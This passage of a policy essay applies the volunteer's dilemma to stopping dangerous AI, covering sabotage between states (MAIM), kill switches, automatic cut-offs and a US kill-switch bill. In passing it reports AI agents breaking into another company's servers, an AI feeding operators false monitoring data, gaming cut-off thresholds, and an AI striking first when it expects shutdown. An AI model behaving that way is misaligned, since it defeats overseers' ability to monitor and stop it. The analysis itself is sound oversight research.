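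A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms, but it can also prevent a response to a danger that few people have noticed. Suppose that ten organisations vote honestly, and that each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, as before, and a 30% chance of recognising a real danger, because the evidence is still faint.

| Number who must agree | Harmless system shut down | Real danger stopped |
|---|---|---|
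| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 62% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.0003% | 5% |

Requiring a second opinion removes nearly four-fifths of the false alarms and still stops most real dangers, but requiring a majority would fail to stop a real danger 95% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity makes matters worse when a group already has a bias against acting alone, which free riding creates. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate, including outsiders affected by the decision, might have voted for the leak. They also admit that mavericks may have done more good than harm in history, but add that people may remember the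 successes better than the failures. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission as evidence against them.

Deference also works much better when organisations tell each other their opinions, because inaction is weak evidence of safety if they may all be waiting for each other. With the same 30% and 5%, suppose nine other organisations have done nothing. If each would have acted on its own judgement, a tenth organisation should divide its odds that the danger is real by about 16. If each would have acted on that judgement only 16.4% of the time, the tenth should divide its odds by only about 1.5.

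### When the right response depends on who is to blame

A government can be right that an attack is happening and still do harm by blaming the wrong culprit. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, published in October 2025, four groups totaling 50 people played members of the US National Security Council, advising the president for two hours on the same fictional crisis. The participants included current and former officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and policy analysts.

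In the first half of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories around the world.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | Attitude to China |
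|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Confront it |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Invite it to join |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks to stop the AI from spreading | Cooperate with it at once |

The players thought these responses ruled each other out, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. In the standard volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer who acts unnecessarily loses c, but everyone stays safe. Here, a government that acted first on a wrong guess could rule out the response that would have worked.

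Suppose the right response would prevent $100 billion of damage and the wrong one would add $150 billion. Acting is better than doing nothing only if the government is more than 60% sure of the culprit. If investigators could identify the culprit within a day, but the delay would add $20 billion of damage, the government should wait for them unless it is already 92% sure. But the players felt strong pressure not to wait, because uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones.

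They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Acting first in this way is much safer for a government that knows it is under attack but not by whom.

Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, and their members disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that an AI might take over. Some players warned that people could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. With millions of possible volunteers, some would attack harmless machines.

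The four discussions can't predict what a government would do, because the participants faced no real consequences. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. But participants had difficulty assigning blame in all four. Real incidents could cause the same confusion. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) reports that during President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. A government less friendly to the United States might have taken such an intrusion for an American operation.

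### Actions that benefit the actor

All these mistakes are honest ones, but some actors would profit from a shutdown even if the alarm were false. Suppose the cloud provider in the opening example also sells an AI model of its own. Suspending the developer's machines still costs it $20 million, but it wins customers from the developer worth g, its private gain. If p is the provider's estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous, and it expects nobody else to act, it gains by acting when:

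p × L + g > c

With L at $100 million and no private gain, the provider acts if it thinks the chance of danger is above 20%. A private gain of $15 million lowers that threshold to 5%. With a gain of $25 million, the provider acts even if it is certain that the system is harmless. A private gain larger than c removes the waiting problem, because the provider no longer wants anyone else to act instead. It also removes the provider's reason to check whether the danger is real.

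If only the first to act receives the gain, each actor wants to act before the others rather than wait for them. An actor that takes time to examine the evidence may lose the gain to someone faster.

### Sabotage between states

States could gain far more than companies by stopping each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it would let the state dominate everyone else. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and they expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction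 that discouraged nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then openly attack its data centres with malware, and fire missiles at them only if all this failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, since large data centres are easy to find and very expensive to bury.

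The two reasons for sabotage fit into the volunteer's dilemma differently because different countries benefit. Preventing a loss of control benefits every country, including the one whose project is sabotaged, but only that country's rivals benefit from preventing domination, and they would want to stop even a safe project.

When two states both have such projects, private gain can start a rush to strike. Suppose neither state loses anything if both hold back, each loses 40 if both strike, and if only one strikes, it loses 10 and its victim loses 100. This is another stag hunt, and each should strike if it thinks the chance that the other will strike is more than one in seven. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how this could spiral, with each state fearing that the other will attack out of fear of being attacked.

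*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the same structure between people and an AI system. In its model, human authorities can trust the system or strike it, and the system can stay peaceful or try to seize control. The model has a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one. A system that expects to be shut down soon has more reason to act first, so a clumsy shutdown threat could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

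### How fear of retaliation brings back waiting

In a nuclear standoff, the threat of retaliation makes a first strike unattractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the prize a state would need before striking first:

smallest prize worth striking for = (I + (1 − π) × D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can reply, D is the damage if it does reply, and I is the cost of the strike itself. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the prize must exceed 122 if the strike is 90% reliable and 1,020 if it is 50% reliable. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation doesn't restrain the race to build human-level AI, because the winner would be too strong for anyone to punish. But sabotaging a data centre doesn't make a state invulnerable, and a nuclear-armed victim could hit back. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*,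 Delaney gives fear of this escalation as one reason China might leave an American project alone.

If several states could carry out the sabotage, the risk of retaliation restores the volunteer's dilemma. All of them would benefit from ending the leader's project, but only the saboteur would risk punishment. The saboteur's net cost is the cost of the attack plus the expected damage from retaliation, minus its private gain. Suppose four states would each lose $100 billion if the project continued. An attack would cost the saboteur $10 billion and bring it a private gain of $30 billion, while retaliation would cost it $100 billion. If retaliation were certain, the saboteur's net cost would be $80 billion, so each state would prefer that another attack, but would rather attack than let the project continue.

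| Chance of retaliation | Attacker's net cost | Chance that none of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$10 billion | 0% |
| 50% | $30 billion | 20% |
| 90% | $70 billion | 62% |

In the first row each state wants to be the attacker, and in the other two each hopes another state will attack. A state would attack in all three cases if no other state could. If the United States led the race, China might therefore hold back, hoping that Russia would attack. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since Russia has little chance of competing in AI.

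Covert sabotage is harder to punish because victims may not know who did it, or even that it happened. States would therefore be most likely to rush into secret attacks and to wait for each other to launch open ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, and that deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

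### Whether the threat would work

MAIM requires each state to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers argues that neither the United States nor China can know this reliably. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American officials might take this for a race to superintelligence and attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough, because counting chips and data centres doesn't reveal better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. A sudden breakthrough could also leave a rival no time to check its evidence before deciding whether to strike.

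Other critics doubt that the threat is credible. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would mostly cause delays, because developers can restore a saved copy of a model. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the simulated crises the essay describes, the two states often sabotaged each other and kept building. MIRI would rather set limits much earlier, on chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power, where violations are easier to see.

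Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by being sabotaged, since it loses its project either way, so it may as well try to build superintelligence. If superintelligence is worth $1 trillion to the state and the attempt costs $100 billion, the state should go ahead unless sabotage is at least 90% certain to work.

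Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the critics are mostly describing the dangers of the race itself. They agree that poor information could cause premature attacks, but expect states to consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM. They propose measures such as inspections and agreed steps of escalation to make premature attacks less likely. They also reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence, because MAIM disables a project in advance and so doesn't depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who attacked.

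On credibility, they argue that even imperfect threats would slow a determined state by forcing it to spend money on defence, and that refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. They expect the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also think limits need not be precise, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit.

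The reply's strongest point is that states in an unregulated race would have the same fears and fewer ways to check them. It is weaker on how the inspections would begin. MIRI had already objected that states need inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, but are supposed to get those inspections by threatening it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with espionage and vague limits, but a false alarm is most likely at that stage.

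Some researchers would instead reduce the temptation to strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise rely on resilience to deter conflict. In the game, a state that could withstand a rival's success has a smaller L, and so less reason to attack on weak evidence.

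Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that MAIM restrains the United States. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. The result could then range from the United States moving its data centres underground to a war between nuclear powers.

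## Arrangements that get someone to act

States that sabotage each other's projects have not agreed on who should stop a dangerous system, or when. Organisations that can talk beforehand have better options, because an agreement, a payment or a law can change the rules or payoffs before anyone has to decide whether to act.

### Naming one responder

Suppose ten organisations can each cut off an AI system. Acting costs an organisation $20 million (c), and each loses $100 million (L) if nobody acts. In the standard game, all ten wait 16.7% of the time, and their combined losses average $200 million. If they agree in advance that the cloud provider will act, the system is always cut off and the group loses only $20 million. Nobody has to enforce this agreement, because it selects one of the game's ten pure equilibria, where no organisation gains by changing its choice alone. Without an agreement,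 the players could not settle on one of these equilibria.

The arrangement fails if the provider does nothing, or acts too late, after the others have stood down. Call the chance of this f. While the other nine rely on the provider, the danger goes ahead with probability f, so naming a provider that fails more than 16.7% of the time is worse than naming nobody. The others have reason to keep relying on it as long as f is below a, here 20%, because waiting then costs each of them less than acting. If f is higher and they know it, each of them acts some of the time. By the same algebra as in the standard game (this extension is original), the chance that the danger goes ahead is then:

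f × (a/f)^(9/8)

This is 17.8% for a provider that fails half the time, and it drops below 16.7% only when the provider fails more than about 84% of the time. An unreliable provider can therefore be worse than one that always fails, because the others still partly rely on it.

A set order of backups reduces the risk that no one acts. For example, an agency might have to step in if the provider has not acted within two days. If each independently fails to act 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time. Adding a third organisation with the same failure rate lowers this to 0.1%.

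But a backup also gives the first responder a reason to wait. If the system costs each organisation $1 million a day, waiting two days for the agency to act costs the provider $2 million, while acting itself costs $20 million. The agency can make the same calculation about the third organisation, so each waits for the next, except the last on the list, which has no backup. The organisations can prevent this by fining a responder more than $18 million for missing its turn, or by making it reimburse the backup. Under the second rule, waiting would cost the provider the same $20 million plus two days of damage, so it would act at once.

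The 0.1% figure is also correct only if the three fail independently. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe six steps for stopping a system in the United States. The developer or deployer detects the problem, then the developer or cloud provider revokes the system's credentials, then the developer shuts down the model. If that isn't enough, the data centre's operator shuts down the building, network firms disconnect it, and finally a utility cuts the power. Each step has its own weakness, such as an account nobody knew about or a generator that keeps the data centre running. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause several of these failures at once, for example by feeding its operators false monitoring data. If there is a 5% chance that the system can defeat all three responders in the example, the chance of failure rises from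 0.1% to about 5.1%, and adding a fourth responder would hardly reduce it.

### Making it cheaper to act

Compensation, protection from lawsuits and shared costs all reduce c. Halving c for each of the ten organisations reduces the chance that nobody acts from 16.7% to 7.7%. Legal protection matters because one of the failures Colgan and colleagues expect is that a developer will be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons.

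Protecting one organisation may be better than protecting all of them. In Healy and Pate's experiment, pairs failed to produce a volunteer much less often when only one player had a low cost of volunteering than when both did. A fund that covers only the cloud provider's legal bills is also cheaper than one that covers everybody's, and it makes clear to everyone that the provider should act.

The terms of the compensation affect how carefully an organisation checks the danger. If a fund repays 90% of the organisation's costs whatever happens, the threshold for acting alone falls from a 20% chance of danger to 2%, and false alarms become far more likely. If the fund pays only when the danger turns out to be real, the threshold falls only to about 17%, but the payment rewards organisations for being right. The fund would also need an impartial way to establish what the system would have done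 without the shutdown.

A government that drafts a liability shield during a crisis gives organisations a reason to wait, unless it promises to cover anyone who has already acted.

Preparing society to survive a shutdown, as Gruetzemacher recommends, also lowers c. If hospitals can switch to an older system, for instance, a developer does less harm by withdrawing the current one. Some preparations also reduce L. Spare generators help a city through both a deliberate power cut and an AI attack on the grid. If they halve both c and L, a stays at 0.2 and the group is as likely as before to do nothing, although doing nothing then causes half as much damage.

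### Making it costlier to wait

A government could instead fine every organisation that was able to act if none of them did. A fine of $100 million would raise each organisation's loss from $100 million to $200 million. That halves a and reduces the chance of failure to 7.7%, the same as halving c. But the organisations would much prefer the subsidy, because in the mixed equilibrium each loses c on average, which is $20 million with the fine and $10 million with the subsidy.

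If every organisation that waits is fined more than c, even when another has acted, all ten act whenever they think the system is dangerous. The group then carries out ten shutdowns when it needed one, and any of the ten can set off a false alarm. Fining only the named responder for waiting avoids both problems.

Fines can't do much about the worst dangers, because a company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it would lose nothing more by being fined. Fines may also discourage companies from looking for dangers. If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, a manager can reduce its liability by cancelling a monitoring project, so a duty to act needs to come with a duty to monitor.

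### Cut-offs that need no decision

If the organisations agree beforehand that a particular alarm will stop the system automatically, nobody has to volunteer when it sounds. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems already halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

Many nuclear reactors have a similar mechanism, in which electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop and stop the chain reaction if the power fails. Often four sensors measure the same quantity, and the reactor shuts down if any two give a dangerous reading. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real danger, independently of the others. If one alarm were enough, the reactor would shut down needlessly 3.9% of the time. With two required, it does so 0.06% of the time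 and misses a real danger 0.05% of the time.

US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. No official has to decide to upset the market, and the shorter halt does little harm because it soon ends. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after the rule had closed the market early on two days. Many investors had apparently hurried to sell before the halt.

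An automatic cut-off is harder to design for AI than for a stock market or a reactor. A share index and a reactor's temperature are easy to measure, but no instrument measures whether an AI system is dangerous. Unlike a reactor, an AI system might also try to deceive whatever monitors it. If it knew what would trigger the cut-off, it might stay just below the threshold or, like the Chinese investors, hurry to act before reaching it.

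OpenAI has partly automated its shutdown process. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), automatic alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Under the 30-minute rule, if staff are unsure, the activity now stops instead of continuing. But the rule might not have stopped the agents in June 2026, because the on-call staff thought they had an innocent explanation for that alert. OpenAI also declined to give Congress the logs of the July breach, so outsiders have little way to judge how such a rule would have worked.

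Other designs build the cut-off into the tools or hardware that a system needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials and can halt anything from a single request to a company's entire account, though a person still has to use it. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a chip that works only with a valid licence. If the licence lasted a week, a dangerous system would stop within a week unless somebody renewed the licence, so it would no longer keep running because everyone was waiting for someone else to act. Harmless systems would also shut down if nobody renewed their licences, and whoever issued the licences would have great power over everyone who used the chips.

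### Assigning an unpleasant job

Some organisation still has to be first on the list of responders, and each would prefer that another go first. They could draw lots, but a lottery may pick an organisation that would do the job badly. Asking for a volunteer may not help, because the best candidate has a reason not to come forward.

Goldlücke and Tröger (2023), in *The Multiple-Volunteers Principle for Assigning Unpleasant and Pleasant Tasks*, study this problem for a job that must be done immediately and without payment. Each group member privately knows how well suited it is to the job and cares at least a little about who does it. All members say at the same time whether they volunteer. In the obvious procedure, one of the volunteers gets the job, or a random member does if there are none. If the job is burdensome enough, nobody volunteers, so a random member gets it.

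Goldlücke and Tröger's alternative is to ask for two volunteers, although one is enough to do the job. If at least two come forward, one of them does it. If fewer do, the job goes to somebody who did not volunteer, so keeping quiet is risky and a lone volunteer is excused. They prove that this procedure always has an equilibrium in which every member, whether or not it volunteers, expects to do better than in a lottery.

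Suppose ten organisations have different chances of stopping an AI system, spread evenly between 70% and 100%, and each knows only its own. Doing the job costs $20 million, and success is worth $100 million to each. The table applies Goldlücke and Tröger's equilibrium conditions to this case.

| Procedure | Chance that the system is stopped |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 85.0% |
| One volunteer required | 85.0% |
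| Two required | 88.5% |
| Three required | 89.2% |
| Four required | 88.7% |
| Always choosing the most capable organisation | 97.3% |

Requiring two or three volunteers beats drawing lots, but recovers only about a third of the gain from always finding the best candidate. Goldlücke and Tröger show that a large group can come close to that ideal by requiring many volunteers.

The procedure requires the group to promise that it will excuse a capable organisation that volunteers alone and send someone less suitable. This promise is hard to keep in an emergency, when everyone would be tempted to accept the offer, and an organisation that expected this would not volunteer. It is therefore better to use the procedure in advance to choose a responder for the coming year, with an authority that can make an unwilling organisation accept the role.

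Organisations that expect several incidents can take turns. If each of the ten handles every tenth incident, it pays $2 million per incident on average instead of losing $20 million. Members don't need to threaten each other, because the one whose turn it is knows that the others will wait. People can also arrive at this arrangement without help. Diekmann and Przepiorka reported in 2016 that laboratory groups playing the game repeatedly tended to take turns when their costs were equal, and to leave the job to the strongest member when their costs differed.

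Organisations can share the burden fairly with a calendar rota, like the one hospitals use for doctors on call, even if incidents are rare. Taking turns by incident makes little sense if a serious one happens every five years, since each of ten organisations would then act once in fifty years and might have no experience when its turn came. A calendar rota needs a rule that whoever is on duty when an alarm sounds must deal with it, or an organisation with an hour left might wait for its shift to end. It also works only if every member can reach the system, which a cloud provider can't do if the system runs on a competitor's machines.

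### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that combines several of these remedies. It would let one official order a shutdown, require developers to keep the means to carry it out, and fine those that refused.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that offers others a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. Officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system or moving essential services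 to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions, through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened outside testing:

- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
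- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court, but that request would not suspend the order. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. A model would have to bring in $7.3 billion a year to match that, so most companies would lose less by obeying.

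The sponsors argue that AI now takes actions instead of just answering questions, and that no law requires developers to keep a working off switch. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) adds that in June the Commerce Department had to stretch an export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's models, and cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares the switch to a car's brakes, which let a driver go faster. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar complaint by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the government has enormous power over these models but no coherent rules for using it.

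Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal site Lawfare, object that such proposals leave it dangerously unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off, and when it is justified. The bill's text answers all three questions, but each answer leaves a gap.

The Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to, and the bill names no official to step in if the Secretary does nothing. The bill also doesn't compensate a company that shuts down its own system, or protect it from customers' lawsuits. A developer would probably have a better defence in court if it acted under a federal order than if it acted by choice, so the bill could encourage developers to wait for an order. The Secretary may also be waiting to hear from developers. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, whereas OpenAI's agents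 took three days to break into Hugging Face and copy its data.

The bill's conditions on revenue and access leave out models that a company uses only internally, and the bill may also miss licensed copies. Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized firm that adapts a leading model for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented data centre, where it breaks into hundreds of organisations and extracts payments from them. The firm would probably earn too little to be covered, and the developer would have no control over that copy unless the new rules required it to keep some. They conclude that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly note that an official has to know where an incident comes from, which intervention would be the least disruptive, and who controls it.

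The third question, when a shutdown is justified, is the most awkward for the sponsors, who say that the bill addresses the problems behind the June and July incidents. In June nobody had reported that Anthropic's models were out of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass one model's safeguards, which is not one of the four grounds for a shutdown. The July breach began inside a test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill excludes testing and that OpenAI had not released the main model. The Secretary could argue that a test is over once agents reach another company's servers, and that a released OpenAI model also took part. But a company facing heavy losses would have good reason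 to contest that, and the dispute could last until a shutdown would no longer help.

Some critics think a kill switch would itself be dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI system that locks its operators out of their own servers and then attacks air traffic control and the power grid. In that case, a switch on those servers would be useless. An attacker could also use a switch to turn off a model that hospitals or power companies relied on. These risks are reasons to protect the switch like any other critical system and to have a second way of stopping the model, but they don't show that developers should go without a switch.

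In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Systems that run in several countries

One national authority is enough when a developer runs every copy of its model, as Anthropic did when the June order led it to withdraw two models worldwide. The United States is the obvious government to act first against such a model, and others can reasonably leave the job to it. But they then rely on an American official who may not count the harm to their citizens, and who could therefore judge L to be small even if it is large for the world.

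Other governments have much weaker powers over an American model. According to The Next Web, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. Such an order would protect European customers from a faulty product, but an escaped system could still attack them from a server in Texas. The Commission's AI Office doesn't publicly disclose whether it has used this power, so another government couldn't easily tell whether Europe had already acted. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government has rejected calls for its own kill switch, and the headline quotes the objection that American superintelligence would overwhelm Britain anyway.

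When copies run in several countries, each government can stop only those within its reach. Suppose a system runs in the US and two other countries, and survives unless all three governments shut it down in time. If each government independently has an 80% chance of doing so, all three succeed 51% of the time. A US law that guaranteed timely American action would raise this to 64%. If one of the other governments had no legal power to act, the American law would achieve only a delay.

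Each government also risks carrying out a shutdown that achieves nothing because the others do not act. Conditional promises can reduce that risk. Goldlücke and Tröger mention Thomas Schelling's idea of "volunteering if 20 others do likewise", and later research in which members of a group promise to contribute if the total reaches a given level. Three governments could sign orders in advance that take effect only when all three have confirmed the danger. None of them would then have to act alone, but any one of them could block the shutdown by withholding its confirmation. Such a promise would be credible only if each government had the legal power to carry it out. For now, the United States would have to rely on the export law that it stretched in June.
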